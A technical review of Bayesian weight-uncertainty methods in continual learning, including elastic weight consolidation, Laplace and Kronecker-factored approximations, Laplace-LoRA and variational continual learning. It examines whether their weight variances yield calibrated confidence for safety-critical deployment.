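# Bayesian weight uncertainty in continual learning and its value in safety-critical deployment

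## Continual learning, weight uncertainty and calibration

Continual learning is the training of one model on data that arrive in sequence, with little or no access to earlier data. The model is usually an artificial neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training measures the network's error on examples with a loss function, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This works well when all the examples are available together, in mixed order, but when they come one task after another, the network tends to lose most of what it learned before. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting.

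Several methods for reducing forgetting come from Bayesian statistics. They keep a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number, and they let a weight change less the more certain its value is. This measure of uncertainty about the weights might also indicate how far to trust the network's answers. Papers in the field often make that connection. For example, in *Towards Robust Continual Learning with Bayesian Adaptive Moment Regularization*, Foster and Brintrup (2023) credit their method with "calibrated uncertainty that is important for safe real-world deployment".

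### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 by training a small network on 17 single-digit additions involving the number 1 until it answered them all correctly, and then on 17 involving the number 2. After a single round of the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones. Its performance dropped sharply even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

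Forgetting was worse than people had expected. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes a 1986 conjecture that forgetting would be mild because the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one. But the changes do not cancel out, and because the loss measures error only on the new task, nothing in training keeps the weights near the values that suited the old one. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are interleaved, so limited capacity does not explain the forgetting.

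An obvious way to prevent forgetting, suggested by interleaving, is to keep the old data and retrain on everything. Companies commonly do this despite the heavy computation it requires, but storage limits or privacy rules can make it impossible. Freezing the weights would also prevent forgetting, but the model could then learn nothing new. Every method in this area has to trade off retaining old knowledge against learning new things.

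### Two benchmarks and three ways to run them

Most of the evidence on Bayesian continual learning comes from variations on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, for example 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task but applies a different fixed scramble to the pixels in each one. The scrambled digits look like noise to a person, but a fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so each scramble is about as easy to learn as the original.

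The same sequence of tasks can be an easy test or a hard one, depending on what information comes with each test image. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings. In task-incremental learning, the network is told which task each image belongs to. On Split MNIST, where each task is a pair of digits, it then only has to choose between two digits, such as 2 and 3. In domain-incremental learning, the network isn't told the task, but the possible outputs are the same for every task, so on Split MNIST it must decide whether the image shows the first or second digit of its pair. In class-incremental learning, the network isn't told the task either, and each task adds new classes, so by the end it must choose among all ten digits.

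The table shows the average test accuracy on Split MNIST after the last task in each of the three settings. It compares plain sequential training, elastic weight consolidation (EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks), and a network trained on all the data at once.

| Setting | Choice at test time | Plain sequential training | EWC | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
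| Task-incremental | Two digits from a named pair | 84.3% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | First or second digit of an unnamed pair | 60.1% | 63.0% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | All ten digits | 19.9% | 20.6% | 98.2% |

In the bottom row, EWC barely improves on a network that has forgotten everything except the final pair of digits. Such a network answers every image with one of those two digits and gets about a fifth of the test right. Van de Ven and colleagues think this happens because preserving the boundary between 0 and 1 while learning the boundary between 2 and 3 never provides a comparison between 1 and 2. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) gives a harder case, in which a network learns 1 against 2, later learns 7 against 8, and must then tell a handwritten 1 from a 7 without having trained on the two together.

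EWC is a prior-based method, meaning that it stores no old data and protects old knowledge only through a penalty or prior on the weights. The main alternative, replay, stores some earlier examples and mixes them into later training. With 100 stored images per digit, plain replay reached 88.8% in the class-incremental setting. The gap between EWC and replay matters to anyone who wants to deploy a prior-based method, regardless of how good its uncertainty estimates are.

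The output layer, or head, also differs between the settings. A multi-headed network has a separate output layer for each task and must be told the task to pick the right one, while a single-headed network uses one output layer for all tasks. The term *single-headed* doesn't always refer to the same test. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) uses "single-headed split MNIST" for the ten-way, class-incremental version, while *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) applies the word to a network with one shared two-way output, which makes the test domain-incremental. Multi-headed results are somewhat doubtful evidence about forgetting, because separate networks cannot forget and can score just as well. Five small ones, one per pair of digits, scored 99.6% in the task-incremental setting of the 2022 comparison, slightly above EWC.

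Permuted MNIST is normally a domain-incremental test. Much of the field has dropped it as too artificial, but it remains common in work on Bayesian methods, where it is an easy way to build sequences of a hundred or more tasks.

### A distribution over the weights

Write θ for all the weights of a network together. A Bayesian treatment starts with a prior p(θ), a distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The likelihood p(D₁ | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the labels in the first dataset, D₁. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over the weights after the data have been taken into account:

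p(θ | D₁) = p(D₁ | θ) p(θ) / p(D₁)

Now a second dataset, D₂, arrives. The posterior given both is proportional to p(D₁, D₂ | θ) p(θ). Assume that the two datasets are independent given the weights, so that for anyone who knows θ, seeing D₁ adds nothing to the prediction of D₂. The joint likelihood then splits into p(D₂ | θ) p(D₁ | θ). Up to a constant, the second of these factors times the prior is just the posterior from the first task, which leaves

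p(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | θ) p(θ | D₁)

The old posterior serves as the new prior, and D₁ enters the calculation only through it. A learner that could do this calculation exactly could delete the first dataset and still reach the same posterior as if it had kept all the data, which is why the approach appeals to people working on continual learning.

Much depends on this assumption. In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) state it as a requirement that θ be a sufficient statistic of D₁, meaning that the weights must capture all the information in the first dataset that is relevant to the second. They also point out that the recursion does not include a task label at prediction time. It therefore fits the domain- and class-incremental settings, but does not describe a multi-headed network that receives the task label.

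A single weight with Gaussian distributions shows how the recursion protects what the network has learned. The precisions (one divided by the variance) add up, and the new mean is the average of the old mean and the estimate from the new data, each weighted by its precision. Suppose that after task 1 the weight has mean 2 and variance 0.1, and that the task 2 data alone give an estimate of 0 with variance 1. The precisions are 10 and 1, so the new mean is (10 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 11, or about 1.82, which is close to the old mean. If the variance after task 1 had been 10, the same data would have pulled the mean down to about 0.18.

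Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a real network, and the methods differ mainly in how they approximate it. The most common choice is a mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean μ and variance σ² and ignores correlations between weights. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues, 2025), for example, multiplies each weight's training step by its σ², so that a weight with a small variance changes less at each step. Below, "weight variance" means this σ², and a small value marks a weight to protect.

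### From uncertain weights to uncertain predictions

An ordinary network turns an input x into one set of class probabilities. With a posterior over the weights there are as many sets as there are plausible values of θ, and the natural thing to do is to average them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

In practice, a program estimates the predictive distribution by drawing a few weight settings from the approximate posterior, running the input through the network once with each, and averaging the outputs.

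Averaging predictions over draws of the weights hides the difference between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model. Imagine two images from the task of telling 1 from 7. For a sloppy scrawl, every draw gives 50% to each digit. For an image in an odd style, half the draws give 99% to "1" and the other half give 99% to "7". The predictive distribution is 50–50 for both images. Further training will not remove the aleatoric uncertainty about the scrawl, but the uncertainty about the odd image is epistemic, so more examples in that style would bring the draws into agreement.

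A standard formula separates the two, using entropy to measure spread. The entropy of the predictive distribution equals the average entropy of the individual draws (the aleatoric part) plus a remainder that measures how much the draws differ from one another (the epistemic part). The total is 1 bit for both images. It is all aleatoric for the scrawl, but for the odd image each draw puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the aleatoric part is only 0.08 bits and the epistemic part is 0.92 bits. An ordinary network has a single value for each weight and therefore gives only one prediction, so its epistemic part is zero by this measure.

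The separation is much less clean on real images. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the formula to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The two estimates rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but using a related formula, they put the unavoidable share at 0.45 or less. So a number reported as "epistemic uncertainty" is named for the formula used to compute it, and may not measure lack of knowledge alone.

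### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models* that this is useful in practice because a user can set a level of trust in advance, accept the predictions above it and discard the rest. If the model is poorly calibrated, the accepted predictions may be less reliable than the user intended.

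The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts M predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps with weights given by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / M) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. Take 1,000 predictions. The model makes 600 of them with confidence 0.95 and gets 85% right, and makes 400 with confidence 0.65 and gets 60% right. The first group contributes 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 and the second 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, for an ECE of 0.08. That may sound small. But among the 600 most confident predictions the model's own figures imply 30 errors, and there are 90. For a user who checks only the doubtful cases, those 90 are the ones that get through.

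ECE also depends on the data used to measure it. The same network can have a low ECE on its newest task and a high one on its oldest, and an ECE that was low in the laboratory can rise when the lighting changes.

Many papers also report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. With natural logarithms, −log p is 0.11 for a correct label given 90% probability and 4.6 for one given 1%, so confident mistakes dominate the average. The NLL falls when calibration improves, but also when the model gets better at telling the classes apart. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) therefore calls it unsuitable as a pure measure of either property, and a drop in NLL does not by itself show that calibration has improved.

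Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has a different aim, which is to give unfamiliar inputs higher uncertainty than familiar ones. Bonnet and colleagues, for example, train a network on 200 Permuted MNIST tasks and then compare its uncertainty on digits from the last task with its uncertainty on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The usual score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Uninformative uncertainties give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

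### Why success at one is not success at another

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the confidence values are accurate. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives a short proof that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged. Suppose a digit classifier is 99.9% confident about every digit and 99.8% confident about every shoe and coat. Its AUC for separating digits from clothing is a perfect 1, but every prediction on clothing is wrong, and a rule that refers predictions below 95% confidence to a person would refer none of them. An engineer could set the threshold between 99.8% and 99.9%, but would need examples of clothing to find it.

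Conversely, a model can have an ECE of zero and be useless for detecting anything. On a test with equal numbers of all ten digits, a model that ignores the image and gives each digit a probability of 10% is right 10% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every image.

These possibilities also occur in practice. In the ImageNet benchmark, the best detector of corrupted photographs was a distance-based method that had trained on the same kind of corruptions, but it could not separate the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones on clean photographs. Two other methods ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than an untreated network did, but had far lower ECE. One of them puts a Gaussian distribution over the weights of the last layer, which is encouraging for Bayesian weight uncertainty. But Mucsányi and colleagues note that both methods used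 held-out validation data to improve their calibration, and a continual learner often has no such data left from its earlier tasks.

Weight variance describes the weights and is only indirectly related to the answers a user sees. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every training image, the weight attached to it is always multiplied by zero. The data cannot constrain that weight, so its variance stays at the prior's value. This variance has no effect on ordinary digits, where the corner is black. On an image with a bright corner, different draws of the weight produce different outputs, and epistemic uncertainty can rise, so weight variance could help with unfamiliar inputs. How far the uncertainty rises depends on the width of the prior, which the researcher chose, and on the quality of the approximation. This mechanism does not ensure that predictions made with 80% confidence are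 correct 80% of the time.

Good performance on old tasks, or uncertainty scores that separate clothing images from digits, therefore does not show that a method is well calibrated. Does a weight distribution kept to protect weights also give confidence estimates that users can rely on, for both old and new tasks and after the data have changed?

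## Protecting weights with a Gaussian approximation around the trained solution

The Laplace approximation, which David MacKay brought to neural networks in 1992, gives a network a distribution over its weights after ordinary training by putting a Gaussian around their trained values. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights would raise the loss steeply, and wide where it would barely raise the loss. Elastic weight consolidation uses this Gaussian to protect what the network learned on old tasks.

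### From curvature to variance

Start with a single weight. Training with a mild penalty on large weights finds a value θ* at which the log posterior peaks. A second-order Taylor expansion around that point gives

log p(θ | D) ≈ log p(θ* | D) − (h/2)(θ − θ*)²

The first-order term is zero because the slope at a peak is zero. The curvature h is the second derivative of the negative log posterior at θ*. Exponentiating the right-hand side gives a Gaussian with mean θ* and variance 1/h, so curvatures of 1 and 100 give variances of 1 and 0.01.

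For a whole network, h becomes the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives of the loss with one row and one column per weight. Each diagonal entry measures how the loss curves when one weight changes alone, and each off-diagonal entry measures how the effect of changing one weight depends on the value of another. The inverse of the Hessian gives the variances and covariances of the Gaussian.

The Gaussian depends only on the shape of the loss at θ*. If the loss is flat there but climbs steeply a little further out, the approximation doesn't capture the climb. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, notes that under some conditions the approximation becomes exact with unlimited data, but that it tends to understate the spread of the posterior when data are finite.

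### Elastic weight consolidation

Suppose a network has learned task A and now has to learn task B. By the Bayesian recursion, the posterior from A should serve as the prior for B. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, replaced that posterior with a Laplace approximation and kept only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. Finding the most probable weights then means minimising

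L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, and θ*_i is the value of weight i after task A. F_i is the weight's Fisher information, which approximates the curvature, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

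A network with two weights shows the effect. Let task A have its optimum at (1, 1), with curvature 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Task B has its optimum at (3, 3), with curvature 10 for both. Plain training on B moves the weights to (3, 3), which raises the loss on A by ½ × 100 × 2² + ½ × 1 × 2² = 202. With the EWC penalty and λ = 1, each weight settles at an average of the two optima, weighted by curvature:

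θ₁ = (100 × 1 + 10 × 3) / 110 ≈ 1.18

θ₂ = (1 × 1 + 10 × 3) / 11 ≈ 2.82

The added loss on A is now only about 3.3, but the loss on B is 16.7 above its optimum, almost entirely because the penalty kept the first weight from reaching its best value for B.

Both tasks do worse when both weights are penalized equally. With the average curvature, 50.5, as the penalty strength for each, both weights end at about 1.33, where the added loss is 5.5 on A and 27.9 on B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues similarly found on Permuted MNIST that a uniform penalty reduced forgetting of the first task but left the network unable to learn the second properly, while with EWC it learned both.

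They also trained a game-playing network on sets of ten Atari games, with each game's score capped at one point, for human-level play. The total stayed below one point without EWC. Adding EWC let the network learn several games, though it never matched ten separate networks. Besides the EWC penalty, the network had other aids, including a few game-specific parameters and a module that identified the current game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the original paper's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. On permuted and rotated digits, they again found much less forgetting with EWC than with plain training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

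### Fisher information and its estimates

The Fisher information of weight i is the average squared slope of the log probability the network gives to a label:

F_i = E_x E_y [ (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)² ], evaluated at θ*

The inputs x come from the old task, and the labels y are drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. Drawing the labels this way links the squared slope to curvature. For one weight, the second derivative of log p equals p″/p − (p′/p)². Averaging over labels drawn from p turns the first term into the sum of p″ over all labels, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The average curvature of −log p therefore equals the average squared slope of log p, so a program can estimate curvature from first derivatives alone, and the result is never negative.

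F is an average per example. With N_A training examples, the curvature of the log posterior is about N_A × F plus the curvature of the prior. As Huszár points out, EWC drops the prior term and replaces N_A with λ. So λ has a natural value. For a task with 12,000 images, λ is 12,000 if the program sums the loss over the images. If the program averages the loss and the new task has as many images as the old one, λ is 1.

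Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe how they computed F, and other researchers filled the gap in different ways. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five of them on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-10, a similar sequence built from small colour photographs. Both tests were task-incremental, with a separate output layer for each task. He tuned λ separately for each method. On Split MNIST all five reached about 99%, against 85% without a penalty. The harder photographs separated them a little:

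| Estimate of F | Labels used for each image | Accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all images | Every class, weighted by predicted probability | 84.9% |
| Exact, 500 images | Every class, weighted by predicted probability | 84.6% |
| Sampled | One class drawn from the predictions | 83.8% |
| Empirical | The true label | 83.3% |
| Batched | The true label, with slopes added over a batch before squaring | 83.4% |
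| No penalty | None | 69.5% |

The standard errors are about 0.7 points, so the results suggest but don't establish that the exact estimates are better. The batched version is the crudest, but it is probably the most common because popular software libraries use it. If two images in a batch have slopes of +1 and −1, their squares average to 1, but the batched version adds the slopes before squaring and gets 0, so the weight looks unimportant even though both images depend on it.

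A subtler fault of the empirical Fisher is that it can be far too small when the network has fitted its training data. For example, if a two-class network with one weight and an input of 1 gives the true label a probability of 99%, the slope of the log-probability with respect to the weight is 0.01 for the true label and −0.99 for the other. The exact Fisher is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99², or 0.0099. The empirical version uses only the true label and gives 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller and implies a variance 99 times larger. The two would agree on average if the network were calibrated on its training data, so that one in every hundred such images had the other label. A network that has fitted every training image doesn't meet this condition, because none of those images has the other label.

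Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, finds the same weakness by deriving a penalty meant to keep the loss on each old example unchanged. To first order, this penalty is exactly EWC's penalty with the empirical Fisher. The loss gradient is close to zero on examples that the network fits well, so these examples contribute almost nothing to the penalty, although later training can still make the network forget them.

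### Three or more tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues allowed EWC to use two separate penalties, one tied to the weights after task A and the other to the weights after task B. Huszár objected that this counts task A twice, because the first penalty had already pulled the weights towards A's solution during training on task B.

The problem appears even with a single weight. Suppose the data from A are best fit by a weight of 0 and the data from B by a weight of 1, with curvature 1 each. Training on B with a penalty for leaving A's solution puts the weight at 0.5, which is the mean of the correct posterior, whose precision is 2. Separate penalties for A and B are centred at 0 and 0.5, so their sum is smallest at 0.25, as if A had three times as much evidence as B. The precision is still 2, so in this example the weight variance is right and only the mean is wrong.

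Huszár's remedy is a single penalty, tied to the most recent weights, whose stiffness is the sum of the stiffnesses from all earlier tasks. Its memory use does not grow with the number of tasks. The developers of EWC replied in 2018 with a note whose title calls the original penalty "empirically valid". Huszár had already granted that choosing a larger λ for later tasks could hide the bias in experiments. Experiments have not settled which penalty is better in general. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that the single penalty kept accuracy higher over 50 Permuted MNIST tasks, especially with a diagonal approximation. On a sequence of five different image datasets, the diagonal versions performed almost equally, with 82.7% accuracy for the single penalty and 83.0% for separate ones.

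Online EWC adopts the single penalty and adds a decay factor. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) gives the update as

F̃_k = γ F̃_(k−1) + F_k

where F_k is the Fisher information from task k, F̃_k is the running total, and γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a task's contribution after twenty further tasks has shrunk to about 12% of its original size. A value below 1 departs from Bayes' rule, since it discards evidence on purpose, but it keeps the weights from becoming too stiff to learn anything new. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for teams of agents that learn by trial and error, shows why that might be worthwhile. Over a sequence of 100 tasks, the performance of standard EWC stopped rising after about 20, while online EWC continued to improve. On the hardest layouts, though, online EWC also forgot more than it did on easy ones.

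### When weights depend on one another

A diagonal approximation treats each weight as if the others were fixed. Suppose task A constrains only the sum of two weights, with a loss of ½ × 100 × (θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)², and training has stopped at (1, 1). Task B has its optimum at (3, −1), with curvature 10 in both directions. The sum there is still 2, so moving to (3, −1) would solve both tasks perfectly. But diagonal EWC penalizes each weight separately with a curvature of 100, so it stops at about (1.18, 0.82), leaving an avoidable loss of 33 on task B.

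The diagonal approximation can also protect task A too little. Raising both weights by 0.1 increases task A's loss by 2, but the diagonal penalty is only 1. If the loss depended on the sum of a hundred weights, the penalty for raising them all equally would be a hundredth of the increase in loss.

The diagonal version understates the uncertainty in each weight and overstates it in the predictions. It gives each of the two weights a variance of 0.01, which is far too small because the data allow θ₁ to take any value as long as θ₂ compensates. The network's answers on task A depend on the sum of the weights, whose variance comes out at 0.02 when it should be 0.01. No single correction factor can fix both errors.

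Storing every correlation between weights is impractical, since a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries, or about four terabytes. Ritter and colleagues keep the correlations within each layer and ignore those between layers. For a single example, the curvature of a layer is the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the curvature of the loss with respect to its outputs. A Kronecker product multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights and a curvature matrix of 100 million entries, but the two factors together have only 20,000. Over a whole dataset, the method averages each factor separately, which would be exact only if the two were independent.

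Ritter and colleagues add the new curvature to the running total after each task, as Huszár's derivation requires. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the Kronecker-factored version kept average accuracy above 90% over 50 Permuted MNIST tasks, close to that of a network trained on all the data together. Recomputing the old curvatures at the latest weights, which requires the old data, brought no significant gain, so keeping the outdated curvatures did little harm on this test.

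Their five-dataset sequence ran from handwritten digits through printed letters, clothing and house numbers to photographs, with a separate output layer for each dataset.

| Penalty | Curvature | First dataset (digits) | Last dataset (photographs) | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each task | Diagonal (EWC) | 97.8% | 53.3% | 83.0% |
| Separate for each task | Kronecker-factored | 97.9% | 58.8% | 85.3% |
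| Single, running total | Diagonal | 96.5% | 53.8% | 82.7% |
| Single, running total | Kronecker-factored | 97.2% | 59.1% | 85.4% |

Accounting for correlations between weights matters more here than the choice between one penalty and several. Most of the benefit appears on the last two datasets, the house numbers and the photographs. This is consistent with the two-weight example, where the diagonal penalty blocks changes that would not have hurt the earlier tasks.

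### Importance scores without a posterior

Synaptic Intelligence, which Friedemann Zenke, Ben Poole and Surya Ganguli introduced in 2017, protects weights without using a probability distribution. At each training step, it multiplies the change in a weight by the negative gradient of the loss to estimate how much that change reduced the loss, and adds the estimate to a running total. At the end of the task, it divides the total by the square of the distance the weight has moved, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The result replaces F in a quadratic penalty.

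Synaptic Intelligence's score is partly related to curvature. If the loss is exactly quadratic and the weights do not interact, a weight with curvature h that moves a distance d reduces the loss by ½hd², and dividing by d² leaves h/2. In a real network, the score also depends on where training started, the noise in the training steps and how the other weights changed. Two runs could therefore end at the same weights with different scores, although the posterior at those weights would be the same. On the five datasets, Synaptic Intelligence averaged 77.2%. It learned the photographs nearly as well as the Kronecker-factored method but lost more on the earlier datasets.

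Memory Aware Synapses, introduced by Rahaf Aljundi and colleagues in 2018, measures how sensitive the network's output is to each weight. The score is the average absolute slope of the output vector's squared length with respect to that weight. It needs no labels, but it also involves no likelihood, so there is no posterior to approximate. Multiplying all of a weight's values by ten multiplies its variance by 100. The inverse of the Fisher information also grows by a factor of 100, but the inverse of the Memory Aware Synapses score grows only by a factor of ten, so it cannot be a variance.

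Both methods reduce forgetting, which means that success at reducing forgetting is weak evidence that a method's importance values are good measures of uncertainty.

### What λ does to the variance

EWC starts from a posterior, and its penalty corresponds to a Gaussian with variance 1/(λF_i) for each weight. This variance could be read as the network's uncertainty about the weight if λ had its natural value. In practice, researchers try several values of λ and keep the one that gives the best accuracy. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for the Atari games.

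In the first two-weight example, λ = 1 corresponds to variances of 0.01 and 1. Raising λ to 10 lowers the added loss on task A from 3.3 to 0.5 and raises the loss on B from 16.7 to 24.6, which someone who cares more about A may well prefer. It also shrinks the variances to 0.001 and 0.1, although task A has supplied no new data. Because the variances shrink when the user values the old task more, they are poor measures of uncertainty about the weights.

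Ritter and colleagues take a more favourable view of λ, treating it as a test of the approximation. They include the number of examples in the curvature, so the natural value of λ is 1, and a best value far from 1 means the Gaussian is too wide or too narrow. On Permuted MNIST the best value was 3. With λ at 1 the network gradually forgot the first task, and with λ at 100 it retained that task but could not learn new ones well. They conclude that even the Kronecker-factored posterior is too wide, and the diagonal one more so.

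This is a reasonable inference for that sequence, but the correction doesn't carry over to others. When they split the ten digits into 0–4 and 5–9 and used the same network architecture, they needed a stronger penalty and searched values up to a million. If λ only corrected the width of the Gaussian, such a large change would be hard to explain. The test itself is part of the reason, because while the network trains on the first five digits, it learns to give the other five very low scores and has to undo this later. They also picked λ by validation error across all tasks at the end of the sequence, which a deployed system could not do without keeping data from every earlier task.

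In the original EWC paper, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the variances more directly by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned a single Atari game. Noise shaped by the inverse Fisher information, which is large where F is small, did less damage than noise of equal size on every weight, so F does carry information about which weights matter. But noise confined to directions in which F was zero should have done no damage, and it did as much as the noise shaped by the inverse Fisher. They describe this as underestimating "parameter uncertainty", but the approximation actually overestimated the variances of those weights, since the game depended on them. This agrees with Ritter and colleagues, though Laplace approximations are usually too narrow.

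Comparisons between methods also depend on how λ is tuned. *EVCL* (Batra and Clark, 2024) combines EWC with variational continual learning, which learns the weight variances during training. Its plain EWC baseline, with λ fixed at 100, reached 88% on Split MNIST with separate output layers. Van de Ven got 99% in the same setting after tuning λ, and 85% with no penalty. The networks and training schedules differed too, so λ may not account for the whole gap. Still, he found that the best λ varied by orders of magnitude depending on how F was computed, and he advises against copying the value from another paper. Some of this variation is harmless, because if F comes out a hundred times too small, a λ a hundred times larger gives the same product. But a variance read from 1/F alone, or a λ taken from elsewhere, could be wrong by the same orders of magnitude.

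The problems above matter more because EWC normally makes no predictions from its variances that could be used to check them. To make a prediction after training, it ignores the Gaussian and runs the input once through the single set of weights θ*. Its epistemic uncertainty is therefore zero by the standard formula, as it is for any ordinary network. EWC can affect calibration only indirectly, by changing the final weights.

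One could draw weights from the Gaussian and average the outputs. Ritter and colleagues suggest using their curvature factors this way, but they report only accuracy. They also mention that earlier work on sampling from such posteriors had to add a constant to the curvature first, whereas their own method did not need one to protect weights. EWC illustrates why. The weight on a corner pixel that is always black has F = 0, so the penalty leaves it free to change, which doesn't harm retention of old tasks. But the weight's variance, 1/(λF), is then infinite, and a single bright pixel could dominate the prediction. A prior would limit that variance, but EWC leaves the prior out.

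### Laplace posteriors over adapters

Computing a posterior over every weight of a large language model would take a great deal of computation, so researchers often compute one only over the weights of an adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has about 66,000 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million.

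Laplace-LoRA, introduced by Adam Yang and colleagues in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), fits a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights after fine-tuning. Unlike EWC, it uses the posterior to make predictions. It sets the width of the prior using either the marginal likelihood or the negative log-likelihood on held-out examples, both of which depend on the model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Yang and colleagues reported better calibration than ordinary fine-tuning gives on multiple-choice reasoning questions, where a model fine-tuned on a small dataset tends to be overconfident. But they fine-tuned on each dataset separately, so their results don't show whether a model would stay calibrated on one task after training on the next.

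The posterior also covers only the adapter. The frozen weights have no variance, so gaps in what the model learned during its original training can affect the estimated uncertainty only through the adapter's correction. Within the adapter, correlations are unavoidable because doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged, so the data can never determine the two separately. A diagonal approximation would ignore these correlations, much as it did for the two weights that mattered only through their sum.

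The same tools are also used to reduce forgetting. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies diagonal and Kronecker-factored Laplace penalties so that a fine-tuned model keeps what it learned in its original training. Its review of earlier work lists better calibration and less forgetting as two uses of the Laplace approximation, but it cites no paper for both.

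## Variational weight distributions and variance-scaled updates

A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the weights after training. Variational inference learns the Gaussian during training by adjusting a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each weight. Several continual-learning methods also use σ to set the size of each weight's training steps, so a weight with a small σ barely changes.

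### Variational continual learning

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, applied variational inference to sequences of tasks. Their method, VCL, follows the Bayesian recursion, so the distribution kept after one task, q_(t−1), becomes the prior for the next. On task t, VCL looks for the Gaussian q_t that maximises

E_q[log p(D_t | θ)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_(t−1))

The first term is the log-likelihood of the new data, averaged over weights drawn from q_t, and it favours weights that fit the new task. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. It keeps the weights close to those learned on the old tasks.

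The first term has no closed form for a neural network, so the program estimates it by sampling. At each step it draws ε from a standard Gaussian, sets θ = μ + εσ, and computes the slope g of the loss at θ. The term's estimated slope is then g with respect to μ and gε with respect to σ.

The KL term does have a formula. For one weight whose distribution moves from mean m and standard deviation v to mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

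KL = ln(v/σ) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2v²) − ½

The (μ − m)² term is the same quadratic penalty as in EWC, with coefficient 1/(2v²). Moving the mean by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty if v is 0.1, but only 0.005 if v is 1. The remaining terms penalise changes in the distribution's width.

If the loss on the new data is quadratic, ½h(θ − a)², its average over q_t is ½h[(μ − a)² + σ²]. Adding the KL term and setting the slopes for μ and σ to zero gives

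1/σ² = 1/v² + h

μ = (m/v² + ha) / (1/v² + h)

This is the exact Bayesian answer for one weight. With several weights, VCL normally uses a mean-field Gaussian, which has the same faults as the diagonal Laplace approximation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the two approximations give the same Gaussian in linear regression.

The Laplace and variational methods differ when the loss is not quadratic. For a weight with a flat prior and a loss of θ⁴, the curvature at the minimum is zero, so the Laplace variance is infinite. The best variational Gaussian has a variance of 0.29, close to the exact posterior's 0.34, because its samples include values of θ where the loss rises.

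Unlike EWC, VCL also uses its distribution to make predictions, so its epistemic uncertainty is not zero by construction.

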